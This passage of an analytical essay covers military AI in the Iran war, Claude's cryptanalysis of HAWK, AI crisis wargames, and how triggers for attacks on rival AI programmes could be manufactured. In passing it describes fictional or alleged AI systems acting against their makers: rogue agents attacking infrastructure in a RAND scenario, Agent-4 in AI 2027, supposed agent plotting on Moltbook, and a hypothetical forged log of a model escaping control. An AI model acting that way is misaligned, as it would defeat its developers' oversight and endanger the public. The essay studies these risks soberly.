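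The total reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Those numbers do not show how much of the pace was due to AI. Planners had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the rate was 300 to 500 a day. Speed also did not guarantee accuracy. On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites press reports that American investigators held their own forces responsible.

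China first responded with public criticism. On 11 March, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could one day lead to the world of *The Terminator*, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*. But in April the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, called the Iran war a turning point and urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call Beijing's criticism hypocritical for this reason.

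Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science also proposed a way to fight an opponent that has such a system. According to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), they would disrupt the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons instead of matching the opponent's equipment. This is a plan for use in a war, and it gives China a reason to tolerate American progress that it thinks it can counter.

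Chinese officers were already writing far more about AI before the first strike on Iran, so the war can't account for all of their interest. War on the Rocks counted 967 articles touching on AI in PLA Daily in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025.

Beijing also responded only with words when China itself was the reported target. In early March, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses. Spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

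### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Demonstrations in other countries' wars have also changed American plans. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly, not the superiority of one type of drone. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. It also reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. The Pentagon still needs Congress to pass legislation, though the memo says the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't.

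Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the announcement without comment. Its article, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), cited an American press report that the Pentagon wanted $74 billion for drones and defences against them. By contrast, when Washington confirmed two weeks earlier that it had weapons in space, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman urged the United States to stop its military build-up there, according to China Military's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026).

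A command that will open in a year indicates what the Pentagon intends to buy but doesn't prove what its drones can do. China has time to respond with drones of its own, and it couldn't stop the plan by destroying any single building or model.

### Claude's attack on HAWK

Code-breaking would be a more unsettling demonstration, because governments depend on codes to protect military orders. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

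Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found the attack. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible. Two copies of the model worked on this idea together. One stopped too early, the other got the idea to work, and they exchanged messages until their conclusions matched. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

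The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, which is measured in bits. Each lost bit halves the attacker's work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a 96-core server could recover a key in under four hours. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

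There is no sign that any foreign government treated the result as a threat. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presented it as a scientific finding, although the university's researchers had helped design HAWK. China's minister of state security named the same model in September, but for its ability to find flaws in software.

The calm reaction made sense because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The American standards agency invites outsiders to attack its candidate algorithms, and in 2022 human researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anthropic had also told HAWK's designers in June and published code that anyone could run.

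A foreign intelligence service could still have worried about two things. The person directing the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the simplest ciphers. This progress is better evidence of growing research ability than a company's claim to have built AGI. Anthropic also gave the American government an advance copy. If the model had broken a cipher that China was using, the American government could have begun reading Chinese messages before China knew of the problem, and it would have had strong reason to keep the break secret.

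Even then, a nuclear power could protect its most important orders. Fearon suggests using printed tables of random codes that only the sender and the receiver hold. If the codes are truly random, at least as long as the message and never used twice, an intercepted order contains no pattern for any computer to find.

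## What sets off crises in AI wargames and scenario exercises?

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from getting ahead, so researchers have invented such crises and watched how people respond. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles such as ministers or company heads, a facilitator describes a situation, and the players discuss what to do. In most exercises about AI, the designers choose the alarming event in advance. A few let the players compete and decide whether and when to attack.

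If the designers begin a game with a cyberattack, they can learn how people react to it and what they want to know about it. They can't learn whether a cyberattack is likelier than some other event to start a crisis, because every group gets a crisis whatever it does. A game in which the players choose when to attack gives better evidence on that point, though it may be hard to say afterwards which of many events led a player to attack.

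### How RAND's "Day After" games work

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says the organisation has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. RAND had used the same format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks in 1995. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how players dealt with an imagined war between Iran and the United States, in a scenario that RAND ran six times in five months and refined as it went.

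*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI version. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the president's most senior security officials, 12 to 18 months in the future, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on the crisis. They discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the president. The facilitator then advances the scenario, usually making the crisis worse, and they discuss it again. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so no opponent reacts to what the group decides.

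RAND chose short exercises about sudden crises because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through specific incidents that demand a response. That may well be right, but the games are built on the assumption that an event will force the decision, so they can't test whether leaders would act on a trend alone. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025 and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

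### A Chinese AGI programme and an American AGI claim

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 5.3 gigawatts of data centres, more than six times the computing capacity at OpenAI's site in Abilene. In the second turn, a leading American company asked the government for direct support because its model had passed a performance threshold that it said was AGI.

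RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players had to judge whether China could really reach AGI in a year and whether an American company already had. Outsiders found it similarly hard to judge whether AGI had arrived when OpenAI's president welcomed "the AGI era" in 2026. Players also argued about what would happen if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage or soon lose it.

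Players' beliefs about AGI can explain why they disagreed, since everyone in a group had heard the same news. Players who thought that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. In terms of the earlier calculation, they put a higher value on L, the loss if the rival succeeds.

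Players also disagreed about whether falling behind China or a threat to humanity was the worse danger. Those who were more afraid of falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

The "aggressive" recommendations included ways to win an AI race without interfering with a rival's laboratories. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some proposals would have given AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A rival might still find these measures threatening.

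Two Moonshots also cannot show which of its two events was more alarming, because every group met the Chinese programme first and the American claim second, and because the second event changed who seemed to be ahead. By then, the players were advising a country that might already have a monopoly on AGI.

### When players don't know who attacked

RAND has also built scenarios around hacking. In Cyber Surprise, China has an advantage in using AI for cyber operations, so players know which country to worry about. Robot Insurgency instead opens with a huge cyberattack whose source is unknown. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the American government is struggling to work out who is responsible.

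All four groups that played Robot Insurgency tried to work out who was behind the attack, and in particular whether China was involved. If it was, players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the system spread.

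The players saw that these responses were incompatible, since a government can hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan and ask it for close cooperation in the same week. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without anyone controlling them, so any government that had spent that week confronting China would now need its help.

The players next wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about this pushed players towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. The players were trying to avoid another attack within days, so their behaviour was closer to preemption than to preventive action. But the finding suggests that an event may be more dangerous if it looks like the first of several.

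Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications. Once players knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back at it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before the crisis, and ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

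I would not read much into the exact proposals.

 

Players had two hours for the whole crisis and no experts to consult who had fought such an attacker. Their dependence on identifying the attacker is a more reliable finding, because it appeared in all four runs and follows from the situation. An attack that has nothing to do with Chinese AI could still start a crisis with China if American leaders wrongly blamed it in the first week.

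### When nobody is sure that it is a crisis

Some events leave players arguing about whether a decision is needed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

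The officials had no clear threshold at which AI incidents became a national crisis. Instead of responding to the attacks, they spent time debating whether they faced an emergency or a routine problem that had grown, which is a difference of degree in Schelling's terms.

They had other reasons to hesitate. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. The government also had no trustworthy way to test the model and relied on what the developer chose to reveal. Acting against a foreign company's model would be politically easier for ministers, although they would probably know even less about it.

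Uncertainty about thresholds also remained when the scenario involved an obvious catastrophe. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create. The virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

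Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had changed biological threats completely or only made existing ones worse. They also had to judge when to escalate, what might deter the states and groups seeking biological weapons, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular culprits. They most wanted better surveillance for new diseases. The accident was more a warning than a trigger for a crisis, but the race for weapons that followed could have triggered one if players had agreed on when to escalate.

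### When players choose the moment themselves

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Typically four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, and compete for researchers, computing power and data. In a 2025 study in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

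According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments which see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. The players themselves treat the leader's approaching deployment as the point at which they must act, without the designers scripting an attack.

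This is some of the best evidence from games that a state might attack to avoid being overtaken, and it is in some tension with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the leading state has more reason to attack. The game may exaggerate the trailing state's motive. Its players know that transformative AI is possible and that somebody may soon deploy it, whereas a real government might doubt both. A player whose team is about to lose also has little reason to save anything for the years after the game. "Sometimes" could mean three games in 43 or twenty, which greatly affects how worried we should be.

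The facilitators also saw that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. In the game, a government that cut off a rival's chips to avoid a fight could therefore make matters worse.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, runs exercises that also leave the main decisions to the players. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler took part in one and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The organisers fixed the pace of AI progress, with AI systems improving themselves until they surpassed people by the end of 2027. The players explored what governments and companies might do along the way. Leaders in such a game already know from the rules that AI is about to become decisive, so they don't need an event to convince them.

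The organisers can also change what leaders believe. In one variant, the American president is unusually worried about catastrophe and leads an international agreement to pause AI. In another, called "Optimal China", a competent Chinese government regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. Comparing these variants could show how much leaders' beliefs matter when the technology stays the same, but it would take many runs, because one bold player could change the result of a single game. After one of the project's games, a participant thought China could have been bolder, mainly by pressing for a deal early.

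### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might surpass people. Its main rivals are two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, China starts to merge its AI research into a national effort. Its leaders want to steal OpenBrain's model weights but are unsure when to do it. A model stolen now would soon be out of date, but if they wait for a better one, OpenBrain's security may be too good.

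In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The model is already speeding up research at OpenBrain, the leading American AI company. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, so the Americans find out quickly. The president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a well-protected site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

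By August, American officials are drawing up contingency plans that include physical attacks on Chinese data centres. In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against its makers. In one of the story's two endings, the company then slows down. In the other it carries on, partly because DeepCent is only about two months behind.

The theft of the model weights turns rivalry into attacks on an AI programme. It has a specific date and a known culprit, and it concerns something that leaders on both sides already consider vital. But the response is covert, comes after the weights are gone, and mostly fails. The leak in October also causes an uproar, but people direct their anger at an American company.

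The co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and added the second branch to show a more hopeful outcome. This method may have kept them from shaping events to fit a conclusion they had already chosen, but they still had to decide when the theft happened and how the president reacted.

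The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and some of the project's later exercises used its pace of development as a starting point. If a theft causes a crisis both in the scenario and in one of those exercises, we shouldn't count the two as independent evidence.

| Exercise or scenario | Trigger | Who supplied it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, six runs | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's AGI claim | Designers | Players often wanted to build faster; they disagreed over confronting China |
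| Robot Insurgency, four runs | A deadly cyberattack, then news that AI agents acted alone | Designers | Players wanted to confront China or work with it, depending on whom they blamed |
| European exercises, three runs | Criminal use of a state-backed model, then the release of a similar model's weights | Designers | Officials debated whether it was a crisis |
| Viral Uplift, ten runs | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus, then a race for similar weapons | Designers | Players wanted better disease surveillance and debated when to escalate |
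| *Intelligence Rising*, 43 games | A rival close to deploying transformative AI | Players | Governments that were behind sometimes used force |
| *AI 2027*, a written scenario | The theft of a model's weights | Writers | The United States launched cyberattacks, and both sides moved forces around Taiwan |

### How far can we trust these results?

RAND repeated each scenario with different people, which helps show how people's beliefs affect their response to one event but is poorly suited to comparing events. To find out whether a theft alarms players more than an AGI claim, researchers would have to randomly assign the two events to otherwise similar groups.

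Suppose that 60% of groups would recommend sabotage after a theft and 30% after a claim. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 42 groups for each event to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. With ten players in each group, the study would need about 840 people. RAND's record suggests that a study this large is possible, but it would have to devote many of its runs to a single question.

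The number of participants can make the evidence look stronger than it is. People in a group hear one another's arguments, so the 119 players in Viral Uplift are closer to ten observations than to 119. Robot Insurgency had 50 players but only four groups. If half of all possible groups would choose a given response, all four would choose it by chance about 6% of the time.

Designers can also influence the results without meaning to. In RAND's summary of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering military options in the first turn, before players have made any decision. Players then discuss courses of action that RAND has written. They might recommend one they would never have thought of themselves, and a real cabinet might think of something that isn't on the list. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, which sharpened the discussion but made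 the runs a little harder to compare.

### Who plays China?

Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts. All 11 members of the last group were officials, compared with six of the 39 people in the other three groups. Analysts may understand AI better than a typical minister, but they have less experience of what a president will approve.

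The lack of Chinese players is harder to fix. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about a conflict over Taiwan in which Americans played China. They moved more aggressively against an American side advised by an AI, partly because they thought it was trying to minimise confrontation. The institute warned that this might be mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that a foreign government thinks as you would in its place.

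Simulations with both American and Chinese teams can reveal misunderstandings that Americans playing both sides would miss. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door simulation he helped organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulated crisis wasn't about AI, but a government that moved its forces to discourage sabotage of its data centres could be similarly misread.

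In Red Kraken, CSIS had an AI agent play Beijing. The agent's attacks on American ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a real Chinese hacking group that had kept access to American infrastructure, apparently to prepare for a crisis. The resemblance makes the agent's methods more believable, but an agent trained on past operations may be a poor guide to how China's leaders would react to something with no precedent, such as a rival's AGI.

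Researchers could solve the problem of small samples by using AI players to run a game thousands of times, but they would then need to know why the AI players behave as they do. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI systems play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute, and they say that nobody yet knows why AI systems escalate. Researchers could therefore measure a model's behavior very precisely and still learn little about how a president would behave.

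### Does the absence of real stakes make players more aggressive?

Players in a wargame may be too willing to use force because nobody dies, or too cautious because they don't want to seem reckless in front of colleagues. Real leaders would also have to consider their careers, frightened voters and generals who disagree. The games also compress months of decisions into a few hours. In a real crisis, leaders might use the extra time to check the evidence, or they might convince themselves to attack.

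Much of this evidence is also about how to respond once a crisis has started. In August 2026, CNAS recommended a game about when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, which suggests that earlier games had not settled those questions. RAND's Breakwater game is closer to what CNAS recommended, because RAND built it to study preventive attack.

A stronger test would show players a rival's AI improving a little each turn and let them attack at any time. Some groups would also see a striking event, such as a theft or a military demonstration, while others would get the same information about the rival's progress in routine reports. If the groups that saw only routine reports attacked just as often and as early, we would have good reason to doubt that states need a trigger.

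## How could someone manufacture a trigger?

In most AI wargames, the designers invent the alarming event. Someone who wanted a real government to act against a rival's AI programme could also invent one, or exaggerate a small one. The table lists four ways to do this, roughly from most to least truthful.

| Method | An AI version | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Publicising a minor or doubtful event | Officials describe an ordinary break-in at an AI company as a foreign attack on its best model | Officials who want action; a group that wants AI stopped |
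| Releasing intelligence selectively | A government publishes alarming reports about a rival's data centres and withholds the reassuring ones | Officials who want action; companies that want public money or protection from competitors |
| Bluffing about one's own capability | A developer hints at a secret model far beyond anything it has | Companies raising funds; a government that hopes to deter attack |
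| Fabricating an incident or its evidence | Someone forges a memo announcing fully automated research | A third country that would profit if two rivals damaged each other; a group that wants AI stopped |

### A doubtful battle in the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in stormy weather and with a broken radar on each ship, the crews of the *Maddox* and a second destroyer believed they were under attack again. They reported more than 20 torpedo attacks and fired over 370 shells. A navy pilot who searched the area for an hour and a half saw no boats, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2008). The commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, soon cabled that many of the reports looked doubtful and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action.

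His message reached Washington at 1.27 in the afternoon. He later sent a more confident message, and the Americans had also intercepted a North Vietnamese report that seemed to describe the battle but actually described the fight two days earlier. Ten hours after Herrick's first warning, President Johnson announced on television that the United States was retaliating. Within three days Congress had authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia, in a resolution that his officials had begun drafting months before.

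The journalist I. F. Stone questioned the second Tonkin Gulf attack within weeks, but official confirmation of his doubts took 41 years. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) describes a study by Robert Hanyok, a National Security Agency (NSA) historian, who concluded that the attack never happened. He found that the agency had left almost 90% of the contradictory intercepts out of its reports to the Pentagon and the White House.

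People still disagree about who was to blame. The Naval Institute article accuses the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, of deliberately distorting the evidence, but the National Security Archive reports that senior officials didn't know about the gaps. The NSA's director of policy denied that anyone had deliberately skewed the intelligence, and Hanyok defended his findings in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. If the kinder accounts are right, nobody needed to plan the deception. Nervous sailors misheard their own propellers, analysts passed on the messages that fitted the reported attack, and politicians with a resolution ready had little reason to investigate further.

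An intrusion at an AI company could likewise be presented as minor or serious before its extent was known. Fireworks AI needed weeks to learn what intruders had accessed in October 2026. A president who had to speak on the first evening could call such an intrusion a problem with some passwords or an attack on the country's most advanced technology, and either description might fit the facts known at the time.

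### Iraq's weapons and the selective use of true reports

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Bush administration said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was close to a nuclear bomb, worked with al-Qaeda and could not be deterred. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) argues that officials repeated the most extreme claims and suppressed contrary evidence. For example, intelligence agencies judged in an October 2002 estimate that Hussein was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons.

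The campaign persuaded most Americans that only preventive war could deal with the threat. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. In July 2004 a Senate committee concluded that the October 2002 estimate had itself overstated the evidence, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). This is hard to reconcile with Kaufmann's view that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies. In June 2008 the same committee found, by a vote of 10 to 5, that some of the administration's statements had gone beyond even the faulty intelligence.

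The case for invading Iraq also included fabricated evidence. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American secretary of state repeated the claim to the United Nations. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

Choosing which reports to share can mislead an ally even when every report is true. Suppose a government has six independent reports on a rival's AI programme. Three each double the odds that the rival is heading for a decisive lead, and three each halve them. If the odds start at 1 to 9, all six reports together leave them unchanged, and p stays at 0.10. An ally who sees only the three alarming reports will reach odds of 8 to 9, or a p of 0.47, well above the one third at which action became worthwhile in the earlier calculation.

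Someone could manufacture a trigger by choosing an alarming figure about AI from several defensible ones. A foreign official could accurately quote either GPT-6 Astra's reasoning score with standard tools or its much higher score with elaborate ones. Estimates of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site vary with the chips the analyst assumes it contains. A minister given one of these figures is unlikely to know to ask which tools or chips it was based on.

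In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The same day, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence that China was racing towards AGI "threadbare". According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the article identified technical errors in the commission's report and described China's plans as aimed at industrial growth and regulation. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He expected the programme to work through contracts with AI companies, which therefore stood to gain from it.

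Kuiken's answer gives a reason to build AGI whatever China does, but it doesn't address the complaint about evidence. The commission's fear looks less far-fetched now that Alibaba's chief executive has publicly described a path to superintelligence, but he did so almost a year after the report. Similarly, Washington could be right that fake accounts were used for distillation and still exaggerate how much Chinese progress depends on it.

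### Khrushchev's missiles

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. He had been making such boasts since the first successful test in 1957. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, according to a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In 1960 the American army and navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 of the missiles by mid-1961, and the air force expected about 200. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

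When his son asked why he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, Khrushchev replied that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that some Americans gained from believing him. The air force could ask for more money, and John F. Kennedy could accuse the government of falling behind during his presidential campaign.

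The bluff lasted about four years. It was hard to expose because American analysts could show that the missiles didn't exist only by photographing every place where they might be. In 1961 satellites provided that coverage, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the boasts were a bluff. By then the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes, though real Soviet successes such as Sputnik were much of the reason. Khrushchev had helped to provoke a build-up that he couldn't match. Air & Space Forces Magazine links his worry about this disadvantage to his decision to put missiles in Cuba.

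A government that believed a rival's boast about having a secret AI model might never find evidence to change its mind, because the model would fit on a hard drive. A satellite could at least check a claim about missile sites.

### Why an AI boast might invite an attack

Khrushchev claimed to have his missiles already, which implied that anyone who attacked the Soviet Union would face retaliation. People who boast about AI usually describe what they will have soon. In the earlier calculation, a boast that raised p from 0.25 to 0.40 would make sabotage worthwhile. It would deter an attack only if it also made retaliation look worse, for instance by raising the expected cost of sabotage from 10 units to 15. A company that tells investors it will have superintelligence next year raises p and gives rivals a deadline for sabotage, but no new reason to fear retaliation.

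The company also can't control who believes its claims. Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had kept weapons inspectors out partly because he feared Iran would discover how weak Iraq was. He meant to bluff Iran, but the United States acted on the bluff. An AI company that exaggerates to impress investors may likewise convince a Chinese intelligence agency. Retracting the claim might not help, because a company with a real secret breakthrough would also deny having one.

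OpenAI's hedged claim about the "AGI era" seems to have done no harm of this kind. It came with a product that foreign governments could buy and test, whereas a hint about a secret model would give them nothing to test.

### Fabricated evidence

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the state-aligned *Tehran Times* posted "before and after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the first picture was a year-old Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, with the vehicles in the same places. AI had generated the second. Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, which made the fake easier to believe. The post drew more than 950,000 views, although the *Taipei Times* (2026) was reporting by 10 March that it was false.

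Iran presumably wanted to look stronger than it was. After a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, Russia published fake satellite images that helped it dispute the blame. AI has made such forgeries much easier. DW adds that few people know what a real satellite image should look like, and that commercial providers had restricted access to high-resolution pictures during the war. A forger could add air defences to a picture of a Chinese data centre, and most journalists would have no recent image to compare it with. Governments with their own satellites could check the picture if they had photographed the site recently.

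Evidence of what an AI system has done can be even easier to fake. Early in 2026, posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to show agents plotting in secret. Reason (2026) reports that at least one of the viral posts may never have existed, and that two others came from accounts linked to people marketing AI messaging apps. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found login credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site, and told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a person or an agent had written a given post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces the posts about AI consciousness mainly to human influence. A cryptocurrency token based on the idea had already risen by 1,800% by the time the paper came out.

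Harlan Stewart, who exposed the viral posts, works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence and might have found the panic useful. A less scrupulous group with the same goal could forge a log showing a model escaping its developer's control. If the group attributed the log to a Chinese developer, the US government might resort to sabotage or speed up its own AI programme instead of agreeing to the pause the group wanted.

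A third country far behind both leaders would have a different motive, because it could gain years to catch up if they attacked each other's data centres. It could hack one leader and leave clues pointing to the other. The risk would be enormous, since both would have reason to punish it if they found out.

### Why doesn't public debate correct the exaggeration?

Political scientists call exaggerating dangers for political ends "threat inflation." Kaufmann gives four signs of it: claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, worst-case claims about many unrelated questions, a double standard for alarming and reassuring evidence, and circular reasoning. Bush officials used circular reasoning, for instance, when they treated Hussein's hostility as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

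The first sign, a claim outside the range of disinterested expert opinion, is of little help with AI because those experts disagree so widely that almost no claim falls outside it. Circular reasoning is easier to spot. For example, an official might infer from a laboratory's secrecy that it has made a breakthrough, then use the breakthrough to explain the secrecy, with no independent evidence that the breakthrough happened.

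Kaufmann blames the failure over Iraq on five things: leaders could redefine the issue, they controlled the intelligence, the public trusted the president more than his critics, the press, experts and opposition were too weak to correct him, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left people frightened. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) counters that neither presidential power nor public fear explains the outcome. As its title suggests, it puts more weight on a political culture in which opponents of a war risk seeming disloyal.

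If fear is essential, a president would probably need a recent disaster before the public accepted an inflated AI threat. But if patriotism is enough, years of talk about a race with China may already have made the public receptive.

The Cato Institute argues that an aggressive foreign policy brings large benefits to a few interest groups and spreads the burden thinly over everyone else, so those groups have more reason to campaign. AI companies only partly fit this account. They gain contracts and protection while a rival looks frightening, but their data centres could be the first targets if the rivalry turned violent.

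All of these explanations assume that the threat was inflated, but they leave open whether the people who inflated it believed what they said. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who think the administration sincerely feared Iraq after September 2001 and those who think it used the weapons as a pretext for extending American dominance. Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is still secret. Sincere leaders might change course if someone disproved their claims in time, but leaders who wanted a pretext would look for another one.

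Correcting for exaggeration can also lead people to underestimate a threat. Cato Unbound's *Misunderstanding the Threat* (2006) argues that the United States systematically overestimated the Soviet threat, with two possible exceptions, one of them in 1945–48. The first Soviet atomic test surprised the CIA soon afterward.

### What limits a manufactured trigger?

Rival agencies can expose one another's biases. The American army and navy had no stake in a bigger air force, and their estimate of Soviet missiles was a quarter of the air force's. Their estimate was still much too high because they also lacked good evidence.

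Allies can demand proof. France and Germany refused to support the invasion of Iraq, and the United States failed to get the United Nations resolution it wanted, but it invaded anyway with Britain and a smaller coalition. An ally that doubts the evidence can stop an operation that needs its bases or intelligence, but it can do little to stop covert sabotage that one country can carry out alone.

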